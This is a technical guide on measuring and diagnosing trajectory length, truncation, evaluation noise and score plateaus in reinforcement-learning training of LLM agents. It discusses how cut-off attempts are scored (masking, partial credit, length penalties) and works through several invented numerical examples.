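Recording length separately for easy and hard tasks can reveal changes that an average obscures. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) compared two search agents that solved almost the same share of tasks, 29.5 and 29.6 per cent. The second used 39 per cent fewer tokens than the first on easy tasks (2,147 against 3,532) but almost as many on hard ones (4,035 against 4,065).

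Each task should stay in the same difficulty group throughout the run, for example one based on the starting checkpoint's pass rate on that task. If the trainer regroups tasks by current pass rate, the easier tasks leave the "hard" group as the policy improves. The group's average length can then rise even though responses have not grown longer on any task.

Percentiles matter because agent trajectories have a long tail. In the coding workload that *Heddle* (2026) profiled, the slowest attempt took more than four times the median time. If such attempts become more common while the rest get shorter, the mean may not change. In this invented example, each batch has 100 attempts and the context limit is 80,000 tokens.

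| Step | Lengths of the 100 attempts | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 at 20,000; 18 at 30,000; 2 at 80,000 | 23,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 2% |
| 100 | 80 at 17,500; 14 at 30,000; 6 at 80,000 | 23,000 | 17,500 | 80,000 | 6% |
| 150 | 80 at 15,000; 10 at 30,000; 10 at 80,000 | 23,000 | 15,000 | 80,000 | 10% |

The truncation rate has grown fivefold while the mean has stayed constant. From step 100 the 95th percentile is at the limit and can't rise further, so only the truncation rate still shows the growth. The maximum is even less useful, since it reaches the limit as soon as one attempt does. The mean also understates how long the agent would have continued, because a truncated attempt counts as 80,000 tokens however many more it needed. Truncation doesn't affect the median until half the attempts hit the limit.

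### Tokens per success

Dividing mean tokens per attempt by the success rate gives the number of tokens used per success, including those used in failed attempts. An agent that uses 40,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time uses 80,000 tokens per success. The success rate should count only full solutions, because partial credit would lower the figure for an agent that leaves repairs half-finished. The figure is unstable when successes are rare, since going from one success to two in a batch halves it.

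The same calculation works for turns. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, T1's starting checkpoint averaged 31.5 turns and solved 49.4 per cent of tasks, or 64 turns per success. The trained agent averaged 94.4 turns and solved 64.0 per cent, or 148 turns per success. It used about 430 extra turns for each additional task solved: (94.4 − 31.5) / (0.640 − 0.494). Whether the extra turns are worthwhile depends on the value of a solved task, but the success rate alone does not show how many were used.

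Shortening attempts can increase the number of turns per success. In *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, a length penalty cut the average attempt from 5.41 to 4.66 turns, but the success rate fell from 29.5 to 22.6 per cent, so turns per success rose from 18.3 to 20.6.

The policy that uses the fewest turns per unit of reward doesn't always earn the highest reward. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports on video-editing agents trained in three ways. The run with the highest outcome reward, 0.394, averaged 60.7 turns, or 154 turns per unit of reward. Another earned 0.356 in 43.8 turns, or 123 per unit. The longest attempts, at 80.5 turns, earned only 0.257.

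### A held-out score at a fixed budget

A trained agent's advantage over its base model can depend on how many turns the evaluation allows. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) gave agents eight attempts per task and varied the turn limit. The trained model's lead grew with the limit, and under tight limits the base model did better on some tasks. A trainer who raises the limit halfway through a run could therefore mistake the effect of the extra turns for learning.

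Each score should be recorded with the limits on turns, tokens and time, and the number of attempts per task. The T1 report, for example, gives a limit of 60 turns in its general description of the benchmarks, but the limit was 500 in the evaluation where the agent averaged 94.4 turns. If the agent will have a tighter limit in use than in evaluation, it makes sense to also track its score at the tighter limit.

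The hardware should stay the same too. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* found a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the most and least generous hardware settings. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since given every task in version 4.0 an eight-hour timeout, which frontier models rarely or never reach. They change the first digit of the version number whenever tasks or resources change enough to require new runs, so scores from versions with different first digits are not comparable.

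Evaluation attempts that crash also distort the score if they count as failures. Du and colleagues evaluated one checkpoint four times and got scores up to 2.4 points apart. After they excluded attempts lost to harness failures, the spread was 0.8 points.

### The tail of the importance weights

Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that tool-using agents can become unstable late in training while loss, reward, entropy (the randomness of the policy's choices) and overall KL divergence all look normal. The warning came from importance weights, which are probability ratios like ρ in PPO's objective, measured against an earlier or reference policy. The 95th percentile of the weights' absolute logarithms grew steadily for tokens written after a tool call but stayed level or fell in text-only contexts.

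Microsoft attributes this to unfamiliar contexts. Tool results can lead the agent into situations where the reference policy gives very low probability to the tokens the agent chooses. Dividing by that probability produces a large weight. The variance of the update grows with the average squared weight, so a few tokens can dominate it. Suppose 990 tokens have a weight of 1 and ten have a weight of 10. The ten account for about half of the total squared weight, although the average log-ratio is only 0.023.

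The effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), is about 600 in this example, so the 1,000 tokens carry as much information as about 600 equally weighted ones. Microsoft treats this figure only as supporting evidence because it depends on the window size. A tail of one token in a hundred would not show up in the 95th percentile, so the 99th is worth logging too.

The evidence is thin because the published experiments were small and short, and they establish no threshold at which to stop a run. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the tail, which supports the proposed mechanism. Logging the percentiles separately before and after tool calls adds little overhead, and Microsoft's open-source Post-Training Toolkit does it automatically.

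### Attempts missing from the log

The averages above cover only the attempts that the system kept. T1's scheduler kept only the first attempts to finish. In one measured step, it cancelled 48 of 561 submitted attempts (8.6 per cent), while the counter of completed attempts showed a full batch. Yang and colleagues note that slow attempts tend to come from the hardest task families.

Suppose the 513 attempts that were kept average 18,000 tokens and ten of them are truncated, while the 48 cancelled attempts would have averaged 60,000 tokens and half would have hit the limit. The logged mean would be 18,000 tokens and the logged truncation rate 1.9 per cent. Without cancellation, the figures would have been about 21,600 and 6.1 per cent. If the slowest attempts keep getting slower, the scheduler will keep cancelling them, and the logged figures can level off while the agent's behaviour is still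 changing. T1's training average levelled off near 21 turns, far below the 94.4 it averaged in evaluation. Different tasks and limits may explain most of that gap, but cancellation could account for some of it.

In asynchronous systems, which generate new attempts while the model trains on old ones, average length can rise at the start of a run even if the policy hasn't changed, because short attempts finish first and fill the early batches before the long ones arrive. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes discarding some early short samples and limiting how many attempts each dataset can have running at once. The system in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) collects attempts before the first update, sorts them by length and draws one from each length band. This balances the batches, but their average length then partly reflects the sampling rule.

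Asynchronous collection doesn't always skew the mix of tasks. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) checked two runs and found that the number of steps in which each task appeared stayed within two of the median. But this check would not detect the loss of long attempts within a task. Detecting that loss requires logging the task, number of turns and elapsed time of every cancelled attempt. Occasionally running a batch without cancelling any attempts would show how large the bias is.

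### How much of a change is noise

For a benchmark of N tasks with one attempt each, the standard error of a score p is √(p(1 − p)/N). With 89 tasks and a score of 50 per cent, that is √(0.25/89) = 0.053, or about 5 percentage points. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, so the standard error at the same score is about 6 points.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this error into prediction noise, which arises because the same model can pass a task once and fail it the next time, and data noise, which arises because another equally good set of tasks would have given a different score. Repeated attempts reduce only the prediction noise. If every task had a 50 per cent chance of success, three attempts per task instead of one would cut the standard error from 5.3 to 3.1 points. If the agent always solved half the tasks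 and never solved the others, repeated attempts would not reduce it.

Comparing two checkpoints task by task is better than subtracting their overall scores. Suppose that, on 89 tasks, the later checkpoint solves 12 that the earlier one failed and fails 6 that the earlier one solved. The net gain is 6 tasks, or 6.7 percentage points. The task-by-task differences have a standard deviation of 0.445, so the standard error of the gain is 0.445/√89, or 4.7 points. The gain is only 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

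*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured run-to-run variation using 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks. The best and worst of ten identical evaluations of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which should make the model deterministic, did not remove the variation. At the median level of noise, a trainer would need 9 runs per checkpoint to detect a 2-point change reliably and 36 to detect a 1-point change. If the tasks on an 89-task benchmark are as unpredictable as these, detecting a 5-point change would take about 8 runs.

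Few trainers have the resources to do that at every checkpoint. Yang and colleagues evaluated every ten steps, with three attempts per task, and Du and colleagues evaluated about every five steps, with one. Pooling results from neighbouring checkpoints makes better use of such evaluations. In a comparison of two training runs that Wang analysed, averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. However, pooling makes it harder to tell when the score changed direction. Because scores are noisy, the best-scoring of many checkpoints will tend to look better than it is, so a trainer should evaluate it again before relying on its score.

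Du and colleagues fit a straight line to measurements logged at every step and treat the trend as noise if the slope is less than twice its standard error. This is a reasonable first filter for turns or truncation, though it overstates confidence when neighbouring steps resemble each other. It is a poor test for over-optimisation in the held-out score, because a score that rises and then falls by the same amount can have a fitted slope of zero. Comparing the latest few checkpoints with those around the peak avoids that problem, provided fresh evaluations confirm the peak.

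## What to do with trajectories that hit the limit

When an agent hits the limit before submitting its work, the training system still has to handle the attempt. The code may already work, or the agent may have spent thirty turns rerunning the same failing test. The system can count every such attempt as a failure, leave it out of the update, or test the code left in the repository and give some credit. These choices push trajectory length in different directions, so anyone interpreting a run's length curve has to know which one the run uses.

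### How the treatment changes the update

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the parser repair. Three submit a correct fix and three submit a wrong one. The other two have fixed the bug but hit the context limit while rerunning tests, and would have submitted a correct fix given a few more turns. Correct and wrong submissions both average 40,000 tokens, and the cut-off attempts stop at 80,000. The table gives GRPO's advantages under five treatments. The last column uses the earlier example's assumption that an advantage of 1 makes an attempt 10 per cent more probable.

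| Treatment of cut-off attempts | Correct | Cut off | Wrong | Change in average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score zero | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | −775 |
| Compute advantages, then leave out of the loss | +1.29 | no update | −0.77 | about −190 |
| Drop before computing advantages | +1.00 | no update | −1.00 | 0 |
| Half credit | +1.15 | 0 | −1.15 | 0 |
| Full credit | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 | +775 |

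Scoring cut-off attempts zero gives a working repair the same advantage as a broken one. The update makes every command in the two cut-off attempts less probable, including the ones that found and fixed the bug. Successful attempts probably contain many of the same commands, so the update also makes those commands more probable, and the two effects partly cancel. But a score of zero also gives the strongest push towards finishing sooner, although GRPO weakens that push by dividing by length.

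Leaving the cut-off attempts out of the loss removes most of that push. If the software computes the advantages before removing them, they still count as failures in the baseline and pull the mean down from 0.5 to 0.375. The update then raises the probability of the correct attempts by more than it lowers that of the wrong ones, and since probabilities must sum to one, the cut-off attempts become slightly less likely. If the software removes them before computing the baseline, they have no effect.

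The two zeros in the last column depend on correct and wrong attempts being equally long. If correct attempts are longer, average length rises under either treatment, and the cut-off attempts do not limit the increase.

### Truncation as a warning sign

The largest body of evidence on truncation rates comes from mathematics problems answered in a single response. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training recipes, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. With 768 responses per batch, truncation rates of 10 to 15 per cent typically destabilised training, and performance did not recover without intervention. Under their final recipe, truncation in the 8-billion-parameter model stayed below 5 per cent for over 90 per cent of training. A run with a budget of 34,000 tokens also remained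 stable, and its truncation rate rose briefly to about 4 per cent before falling below 2. In a larger mixture-of-experts model, truncation never exceeded 2 per cent.

Khatri and colleagues suggest that truncation does harm by shrinking the effective batch, which is the set of responses left after excluding truncated ones. They note that a run with 2,048 responses per batch stayed stable at truncation rates near 7 per cent. But batch size can't be the whole explanation, because a batch of 768 still has about 650 usable responses at a 15 per cent truncation rate, and their final recipe trained well with batches of only 512. Which responses are excluded may matter more. Hard problems tend to need long answers, so excluding truncated responses removes a larger share of the training data on hard problems than on easy ones.

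Truncation and decline may also share a cause. The baseline recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Computing the model's final layer at higher precision delayed this to about 6,000, and a different loss function delayed it to about 7,000. Neither change directly targets response length. These runs inserted a phrase telling the model to stop reasoning and answer, so a response could overrun only if the model kept going after that phrase. A rising truncation rate may therefore have been an early sign that the model was no longer following the instruction.

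*EARL* (Tan, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2025) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained to play tic-tac-toe in episodes of about three turns. GPU memory limited each episode to 8,192 tokens. The model wrote more in each turn as training went on, and by step 13 its episodes had reached the limit. The average return then dropped sharply, and learning collapsed after step 15. Tan and colleagues attribute the collapse to low-quality data from truncated reasoning in the batches. This is plausible, but they describe only one run and did not repeat it with a higher limit. The paper's experiments measure the speed of a training system on a different game, so they don't show whether a higher limit would have prevented the collapse.

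Both studies show an association between truncation and failure, but neither isolates over-optimisation as the cause. In the tic-tac-toe run, the training return itself collapsed instead of staying high. Khatri and colleagues used held-out problems, but they drew them from the training pool and checked the answers the same way, so they would have missed a flaw in the scoring.

It is reasonable to start reading cut-off attempts when the truncation rate reaches 10 per cent, but that threshold is a poor rule for stopping an agentic run. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports a truncation rate of about 20 per cent early in the training of a software agent. Its developers dealt with this by changing the reward.

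### Scoring zero and the soft penalty

Counting a cut-off attempt as a failure is the simplest policy, and it matches real use when an unfinished attempt is worthless to the user. Some trainers set a low limit on purpose, as a crude length penalty. The drawback is that under an 80,000-token limit, an agent that finishes at 79,000 tokens gets full reward, while one that needs a few more turns gets none.

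*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, replaces this cliff with a slope. It gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, then adds a penalty that depends on the response's length L:

- 0 if L is at most 16,384 tokens
- (16,384 − L) / 4,096 if L is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1 beyond that

A right answer of 18,432 tokens earns 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. One that finishes exactly at the 20,480-token limit earns 0, which is better than the −1 for a short wrong answer. A response that hits the limit without answering gets −1 for the missing answer and −1 for length, for a total of −2. The length penalty starts growing 4,096 tokens before the limit, so training pushes the model to shorten its responses before they get cut off.

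*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) adapted the penalty for agents by counting turns instead of tokens. The basic reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the penalty reaches 1 at the turn limit, so a successful repair that uses every allowed turn earns 0, the same as a quick failure. Anyone reusing the formula should check it against their reward scale, because the same penalty can leave a slow success well ahead of a failure if the gap between the two rewards is larger.

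DAPO's results weakly support the soft penalty. Its developers added techniques one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter model and measured average accuracy over 32 attempts at AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The soft penalty was the third technique added, and it raised the score from 38 to 41 per cent. Its share of the total gain might have been larger or smaller if they had added the techniques in a different order.

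### The dispute over filtering

The first technique *DAPO* lists is overlong filtering, which leaves truncated responses out of the loss. It raised the score from 30 to 36 per cent and made training more stable. *DAPO* explains that penalising sound reasoning only because it ran too long adds noise and may confuse the model about whether the reasoning was valid.

Several teams have applied the idea to agents. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) masks attempts that run too long or take too many turns, partly to avoid discouraging long exploration. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) drops very long failures because it is hard to tell which step went wrong. It also treats very short successes as having little to teach. Each exclusion has a sensible rationale, but together they push the run towards longer attempts. Long failures and short successes make the covariance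 between length and reward negative, so removing both leaves less pressure to be brief.

The best-known version for agents is compact filtering, from Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), a coding agent with 32 billion parameters. It masks any attempt that reaches the context limit, the turn limit or a 20-minute timeout. Together AI reports that filtering prevented or delayed a collapse in reward in a comparison using a 14-billion-parameter model. The company's explanation is that an agent may stumble on a correct patch within ten steps, not realise it, and go on to edit random files. If the final state still passes the tests, training reinforces the aimless editing along with the fix. With filtering, an attempt can earn reward only if the agent deliberately submits it.

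Golubev and colleagues warn against discarding attempts that exceed the context limit. In their runs, the agent had often got stuck in a loop during these attempts, repeating the same actions. Discarding them removes the negative examples of looping, so the agent never gets a penalty for it, and loops can become more frequent as training goes on. Golubev and colleagues base this warning on experience and don't report a controlled comparison.

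The two accounts are compatible. Together AI's explanation implies that, without the filter, a cut-off attempt that passed the tests earned full credit. As the last row of the table shows, full credit makes cut-off attempts more probable and raises average length. Golubev and colleagues were worried about failed attempts, which would otherwise have earned zero or a penalty. Filtering can be better than rewarding aimless success but worse than penalising loops. Whether it helps a given run depends on how the cut-off attempts would otherwise have been treated and how many of them had solved the task.

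The blogger kalomaze, in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, objects to masking more generally: "Masking does not induce pressure. It is the absence of pressure." Users still get the model's overlong attempts, so training with masking estimates success on a different set of attempts from the one users see. kalomaze also criticises the order of operations in the second row of the table, where an attempt counts towards the baseline but is then dropped from the update. According to software documentation quoted in the post, most of the DAPO experiments, including the best one, ran without overlong filtering. This makes it hard to say how much the filter contributed to the final result.

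The post cites the Open-R1 project as a warning. Its developers called filtering essential to stability, then found that rewards rose while scores on separate evaluations fell. They attributed this to small batches and reported that larger ones largely fixed it. kalomaze thinks their graphs show a collapse that larger batches only delayed, but concedes that there are too many confounding factors to prove that filtering caused it.

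If the logged reward covers only the attempts that enter the loss, filtering can produce this mismatch just by changing which attempts are counted. Suppose that early in a run 5 per cent of attempts hit the limit and half of the rest succeed, for a true success rate of 47.5 per cent. Later, 30 per cent hit the limit and 60 per cent of the rest succeed. The logged reward has risen from 0.50 to 0.60, but the true success rate has fallen to 42 per cent. A trainer who filters should therefore log success over all attempts, counting the cut-off ones as they would count in use.

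In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that filtering makes responses grow longer. They trained small models to write programs in a single response and varied the share of truncated responses that they masked. With more masking, responses grew faster and settled closer to the limit. Masking only 30 per cent of the qualifying responses produced growth about as fast as masking all of them. Under heavy masking, performance rose quickly and then declined, while with less masking it rose for longer and reached a higher peak.

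That is close to the plateau pattern, and the trainers produced it by changing how they handled truncation, without changing the tests that supplied the reward. Like growth from a biased loss, it isn't over-optimisation in the strict sense. A trainer who saw the same curves without knowing about the mask could spend weeks looking for a flaw in the tests.

Li and colleagues still got their best results with selective masking. They masked a random portion of the truncated responses that had not given a wrong answer and were not repeating themselves, which they tested by checking that the last 128 tokens differed from the 128 before them. *AgentOmnia* (2026), which also warns that masking can bias a model towards longer responses, treats cut-off agent attempts similarly. It excludes from training those that pass basic checks, such as one for repeated tool calls, and gives the rest a negative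 reward.

Sorting trajectories this way addresses much of the objection from Golubev and colleagues, because loops stay in the training data as failures. Its weakness is loop detection, since a check for identical text would miss an agent that reruns one failing test forty times if each log has a new timestamp. Comparing commands and their exit codes would probably catch more loops than comparing tokens.

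Filtering is uncontroversial when the policy did not cause the failure. *SWE-Master* masks attempts whose container failed to start, and AgentOmnia discards attempts spoiled by service outages. Timeouts are harder to classify, but logging the time spent in each command helps distinguish those caused by overloaded servers from those caused by badly chosen commands.

### Partial credit for finished work

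In a coding task, running the tests on whatever the agent left behind shows whether a truncated attempt had already succeeded. *SWE-Master* did this and found that about 24.3 per cent of its truncated attempts had resolved the issue. With truncation near 20 per cent, roughly one attempt in twenty was a working repair that training had scored as a failure. The agent had usually kept verifying a fix that already worked, or written its own tests, which were stricter than the task required. Under the original reward, the average training score declined and training eventually collapsed.

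*SWE-Master* uses forced submission. When an attempt runs out of tokens, turns or time, the system submits the current state of the repository and multiplies the result by 0.5. The environment also tells the agent after every turn how many turns remain. Early truncation had looked alarming, but with these changes in place the training reward rose steadily while turns increased, and the 32-billion-parameter agent's held-out score on SWE-bench Verified improved from 57.8 to 61.4 per cent.

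In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) use the same figure for a coding agent with 4 billion parameters. A solved attempt that reaches a limit on context, tokens per turn, turns or time earns 0.5, and every unsolved attempt earns zero. They switched off both DAPO's linear penalty and its mask.

The effect of half credit depends on the other rewards in the group. In the worked example, the cut-off attempts get an advantage of zero only because the group's mean reward is 0.5. On an easier task, with five finished successes, two solved but cut-off attempts and one failure, the mean is 0.75 and the cut-off attempts get −0.71, so the agent learns to submit sooner. On a hard task that only the two cut-off attempts solve, they get +1.73. They would also get +1.73 with full credit, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the difference between half and full credit.

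In FrogNano, which divides by the standard deviation, the discount therefore disappears on the tasks where attempts are most likely to run long. *SWE-Master* skips that division, so half credit always carries half the weight in such a group. Losing the discount is not necessarily a fault, since a late solution to a hard task may be the only thing the agent can learn from. But trainers who want a lasting preference for finished work should check the advantages as well as the rewards.

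The right amount of credit also depends on what happens to unfinished work when the agent is deployed. If the surrounding software collects the agent's changes when time runs out, as Kim and colleagues do in their evaluations, a correct repair is useful even if the agent never submitted it. It is much less useful if a person has to find it among later edits. Neither paper reports a comparison of credit values, so there is little evidence for choosing 0.5 over any other figure.

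Partial credit works less well for tasks without a state that can be tested. A research agent that hits the limit may have gathered all the evidence but written no answer. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains such agents, penalises only unsuccessful attempts for looping or hitting the limit, so a slow success keeps its reward. It also prevents the total reward from falling below zero, so the penalties have no effect on an attempt that has earned no partial reward.

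### Keeping attempts away from the limit

Instead of scoring cut-off attempts differently, developers can train the model to stop in time or raise the limit. Before trying either, it is worth checking that the agent can end an attempt correctly. Under one widely used software interface, about 96 per cent of attempts by FrogNano's starting model reached the turn limit, often because the model never issued the required command to finish, a problem that no treatment of truncated attempts would have fixed. Kim and colleagues built a simpler interface in which any reply without a tool call ends the attempt. With this interface, the starting model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 8.3 to 37.2 per cent, while a much larger model scored 66.5 per cent under both.

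**Forced interruption.** Khatri and colleagues inserted their stop phrase at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens so that the model would learn to answer after different amounts of reasoning. Replacing the interruptions with a DAPO-style penalty did not improve results in a 16,000-GPU-hour comparison. Interruption ensures that each attempt ends with an answer to score, but the model never has to learn when to stop, so the same interruption may have to remain in place during use.

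The limit on a single turn also matters for agents. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *T2PO*, describe a shopping agent that reasoned at length about contradictory requirements when the obvious move was to click through to the next page. It reached the 500-token limit before writing any action, so the environment could not parse its reply. The agent's record of past actions already contained the fragment "on, but maybe that's", apparently left by an earlier cut-off turn. An overlong turn can waste one of the agent's limited steps and leave stray text in the context for the next.

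Wang, Cui and colleagues tested limits of 300, 500 and 700 tokens per turn. The 300-token limit cut off a large share of outputs. Raising the limit from 500 to 700 barely changed the average output length, which suggests that 500 was enough for this task. Trainers can run the same test on their own tasks. If average length rises with the limit, either the lower limit was cutting off useful work or the agent writes as much as the limit allows. Trainers should be able to tell which by comparing success rates.

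They also tried a fixed limit on reasoning, after which the agent must write an action. With this limit, the agent succeeded on 79.2 per cent of shopping tasks, compared with 73.8 per cent for the baseline algorithm. Their own method, which stops the reasoning once the model's uncertainty levels off and also regenerates unproductive turns, reached 81.6 per cent. The fixed limit therefore achieved most of that method's gain over the baseline, at least in an environment where each step is a simple search or click.

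**A larger budget** helps attempts that are making progress but only lengthens those that are looping. Increasing the budget in Khatri and colleagues' recipe raised the projected ceiling on the pass rate from 0.610 to 0.645, but reaching half of the eventual gain took about 11,300 GPU-hours instead of 2,500.

Golubev and colleagues trained their software agent first with a 65,000-token context, then with 131,000 tokens and twice as many turns. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 35.7 to 39.0 per cent in the second stage. But they evaluated each stage at its own context length and changed the task difficulty, batch size and clipping between stages, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the longer context and extra turns in training. On two sets of newer tasks, the scores hardly changed, from 36.5 to 35.0 per cent and from 31.2 to 31.7 per cent.

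Letting the agent continue a sample of cut-off attempts with double the budget shows how many would have succeeded with more room. If a third of them succeed, scoring cut-off attempts as failures adds a lot of noise, and a higher limit may be worth the extra compute. If almost none do, the limit is ending attempts that had already failed, and zero is close to the right score.

Kim and colleagues tested compaction on the finished FrogNano agent, which wrote its own summaries. With compaction, a 64,000-token window matched the performance of the full 131,000-token window, but only 4 per cent of attempts triggered a summary, so most had enough room without one. Compaction helped more with a 16,000-token window, where 87 per cent of attempts triggered it, typically four times each.

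Training with compaction requires deciding which text gets credit for the reward. *ClawGym II* (2026) splits each attempt at its compaction points and trains on the segments of task-solving work. It leaves out the calls that write the summaries, because the final reward is weak evidence of whether a particular summary was good. The drawback is that the model gets no direct training in writing summaries, even though the rest of the attempt depends on them. Splitting can also give compacted attempts more weight in the update. If each segment counts as a separate sequence and gets the attempt's full advantage, an attempt with five segments has five times the weight of one that never needed a summary.

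Compaction can also fail without anyone noticing. Most of T1's summaries did not fit their budget, and Kim and colleagues describe a configuration in which compaction never starts. If the trigger is 90 per cent of a 131,000-token window but the inference server stops at 65,000, every long attempt hits the server's limit before the agent can summarise, even though compaction is turned on in the settings file.

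## How to diagnose a plateau

A held-out score can plateau because the model is over-optimised, the context limit is tight, a compaction trigger never fires, or the model has learned most of what it can from its tasks. The training curves look similar in all these cases, so a trainer needs tests that distinguish between the causes.

In a hypothetical run, a coding agent trains on a pass/fail reward with a context limit of 80,000 tokens. Its trainers evaluate it on 500 held-out tasks, with one attempt at each, and measure token use and truncation on those attempts.

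| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Held-out score | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Mean tokens per attempt | 20,000 | 38,000 |
| Truncation rate | 2% | 12% |
| Tokens per success | about 38,000 | about 73,000 |

The only firm conclusion so far is that a solved task takes nearly twice as many tokens as before. The score may not even be flat. If the late checkpoint solved 38 new tasks and failed 38 that were solved before, the standard error of the change is 1.7 percentage points, so the true score could have risen or fallen by about three percentage points.

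The rise in training reward may not be real either. If the log leaves out truncated attempts, and truncation is as common in training as in evaluation, success over all training attempts rose from 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.588 to 0.88 × 0.68 = 0.598, which is one point rather than eight.

The types of failure have also changed. Both checkpoints solved 260 tasks, but the late one submitted wrong work on 180, down from 230, and hit the limit on 60, up from 10. Among attempts that finished, success rose from 53 to 59 per cent. The late checkpoint may be a better agent that needs a larger limit. It may instead have replaced 50 wrong submissions with 50 attempts that never end, in which case a larger limit would waste compute.

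### Ordinary saturation

Saturation means that a run is approaching the best score its recipe can reach. Khatri and colleagues describe it with a sigmoid curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate climbs.

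For their main recipe on an 8-billion-parameter model, the fitted values were A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours. If the starting pass rate were 0.30, the curve would reach 0.544 at 5,000 GPU-hours, 0.589 at 10,000, 0.604 at 20,000 and 0.608 at 40,000. The last doubling of compute adds less than half a percentage point. A run that follows this curve is healthy, even when its score has almost stopped rising.

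A trainer can test a plateau by fitting the curve to the first half of the run and checking whether later scores fall on its extension. Khatri and colleagues usually discarded the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the reward climbs too fast to fit the curve. They then tried a grid of values for A and C_mid and found the best B for each pair. In their longest run, a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000. Based on three repeats of one recipe, they treated differences in A of less than 0.02 as noise.

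If the invented run's early scores implied a ceiling of 0.53, a flat 0.52 fits the curve. If they implied a score of 0.60 by now, something is keeping the score below its expected level. Saturation can't explain a real fall in the score, because the curve never goes down.

Agentic runs seldom provide enough data to fit a curve well. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve for their longest run to about 75 evaluations, each with 16,000 responses, whereas Yang and colleagues evaluated T1 only every ten steps, on 89 tasks. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that when runs stopped before the plateau, the data only weakly determined the asymptote, A.

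Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the sigmoid with a curve that has no ceiling, a straight line on a logarithmic compute scale. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs, where the fits were often nearly indistinguishable, and then continued training to step 350. One run stayed closer to the straight line and the other levelled off. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

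A good fit doesn't rule out over-optimisation, because Gao and colleagues' curve is also nearly level around its peak. A poor fit can have other causes. Khatri and colleagues saw small-batch runs stall on outside benchmarks while their scores on held-out problems from the training pool kept rising. Larger batches avoided the stall with no change to the scoring.

Another way to check for saturation is to look in the training log at the share of tasks on which every attempt gets the same score. GRPO learns nothing from these tasks. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the share rose from 44.7 to 51.4 per cent between the first and last pass through the data, because the agent was solving more tasks on every attempt. Harder tasks might restart progress in a run like that.

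### Comparing checkpoints at equal token budgets

If saturation doesn't explain the plateau, the easiest test is to score both checkpoints at several token limits. Existing logs are enough for a rough version, which counts an attempt as a success at a 40,000-token limit only if the agent had submitted correct work by that point.

*When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026), a study of agents that search a memory, applies several budgets to the same finished attempts in this way. It notes that telling the agent about each budget would change its behaviour. The logs therefore show how quickly an agent works with a large budget, but measuring how well it adapts to a smaller one requires new attempts. *GlyphBench* (2026) uses new samples at each limit and reports truncation and mean length alongside accuracy. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, training raised accuracy while truncation fell from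 22.6 to 6.5 per cent and mean length fell from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700, so better results don't always need longer responses.

Suppose the invented run's early checkpoint scores 36, 50 and 52 per cent at 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 tokens, and its late checkpoint scores 18, 38 and 52 per cent. The late checkpoint needs more tokens to reach the same score, but its score is still rising at the limit, while the early one's has levelled off. Either a limit that is too small or an agent that does the same work less efficiently would produce these figures.

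An agent can also score poorly at a small budget because it has learned to recover from mistakes but makes more of them. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after training, starting from identical points in a coding task. The trained model chose the better next step only 46.8 per cent of the time, but 67.3 per cent of the time after a deliberately inserted mistake. During training, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average score of single steps fell by 0.097. Such an agent works well if it has time to recover, so the most important budget to test is the one it will have in use.

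### Comparing attempts of similar length

A change in mean length is ambiguous. *My FAULT* (2026) notes that a lower mean can reflect shorter successes, or successes that have replaced failures cut off at the limit. A higher mean can likewise reflect longer finished attempts or more truncated ones. If every truncated attempt in the invented run used its full 80,000 tokens, the mean length of finished attempts grew from about 18,800 tokens to 32,300. That growth explains about two thirds of the increase in the overall mean, and the extra truncated attempts explain the rest.

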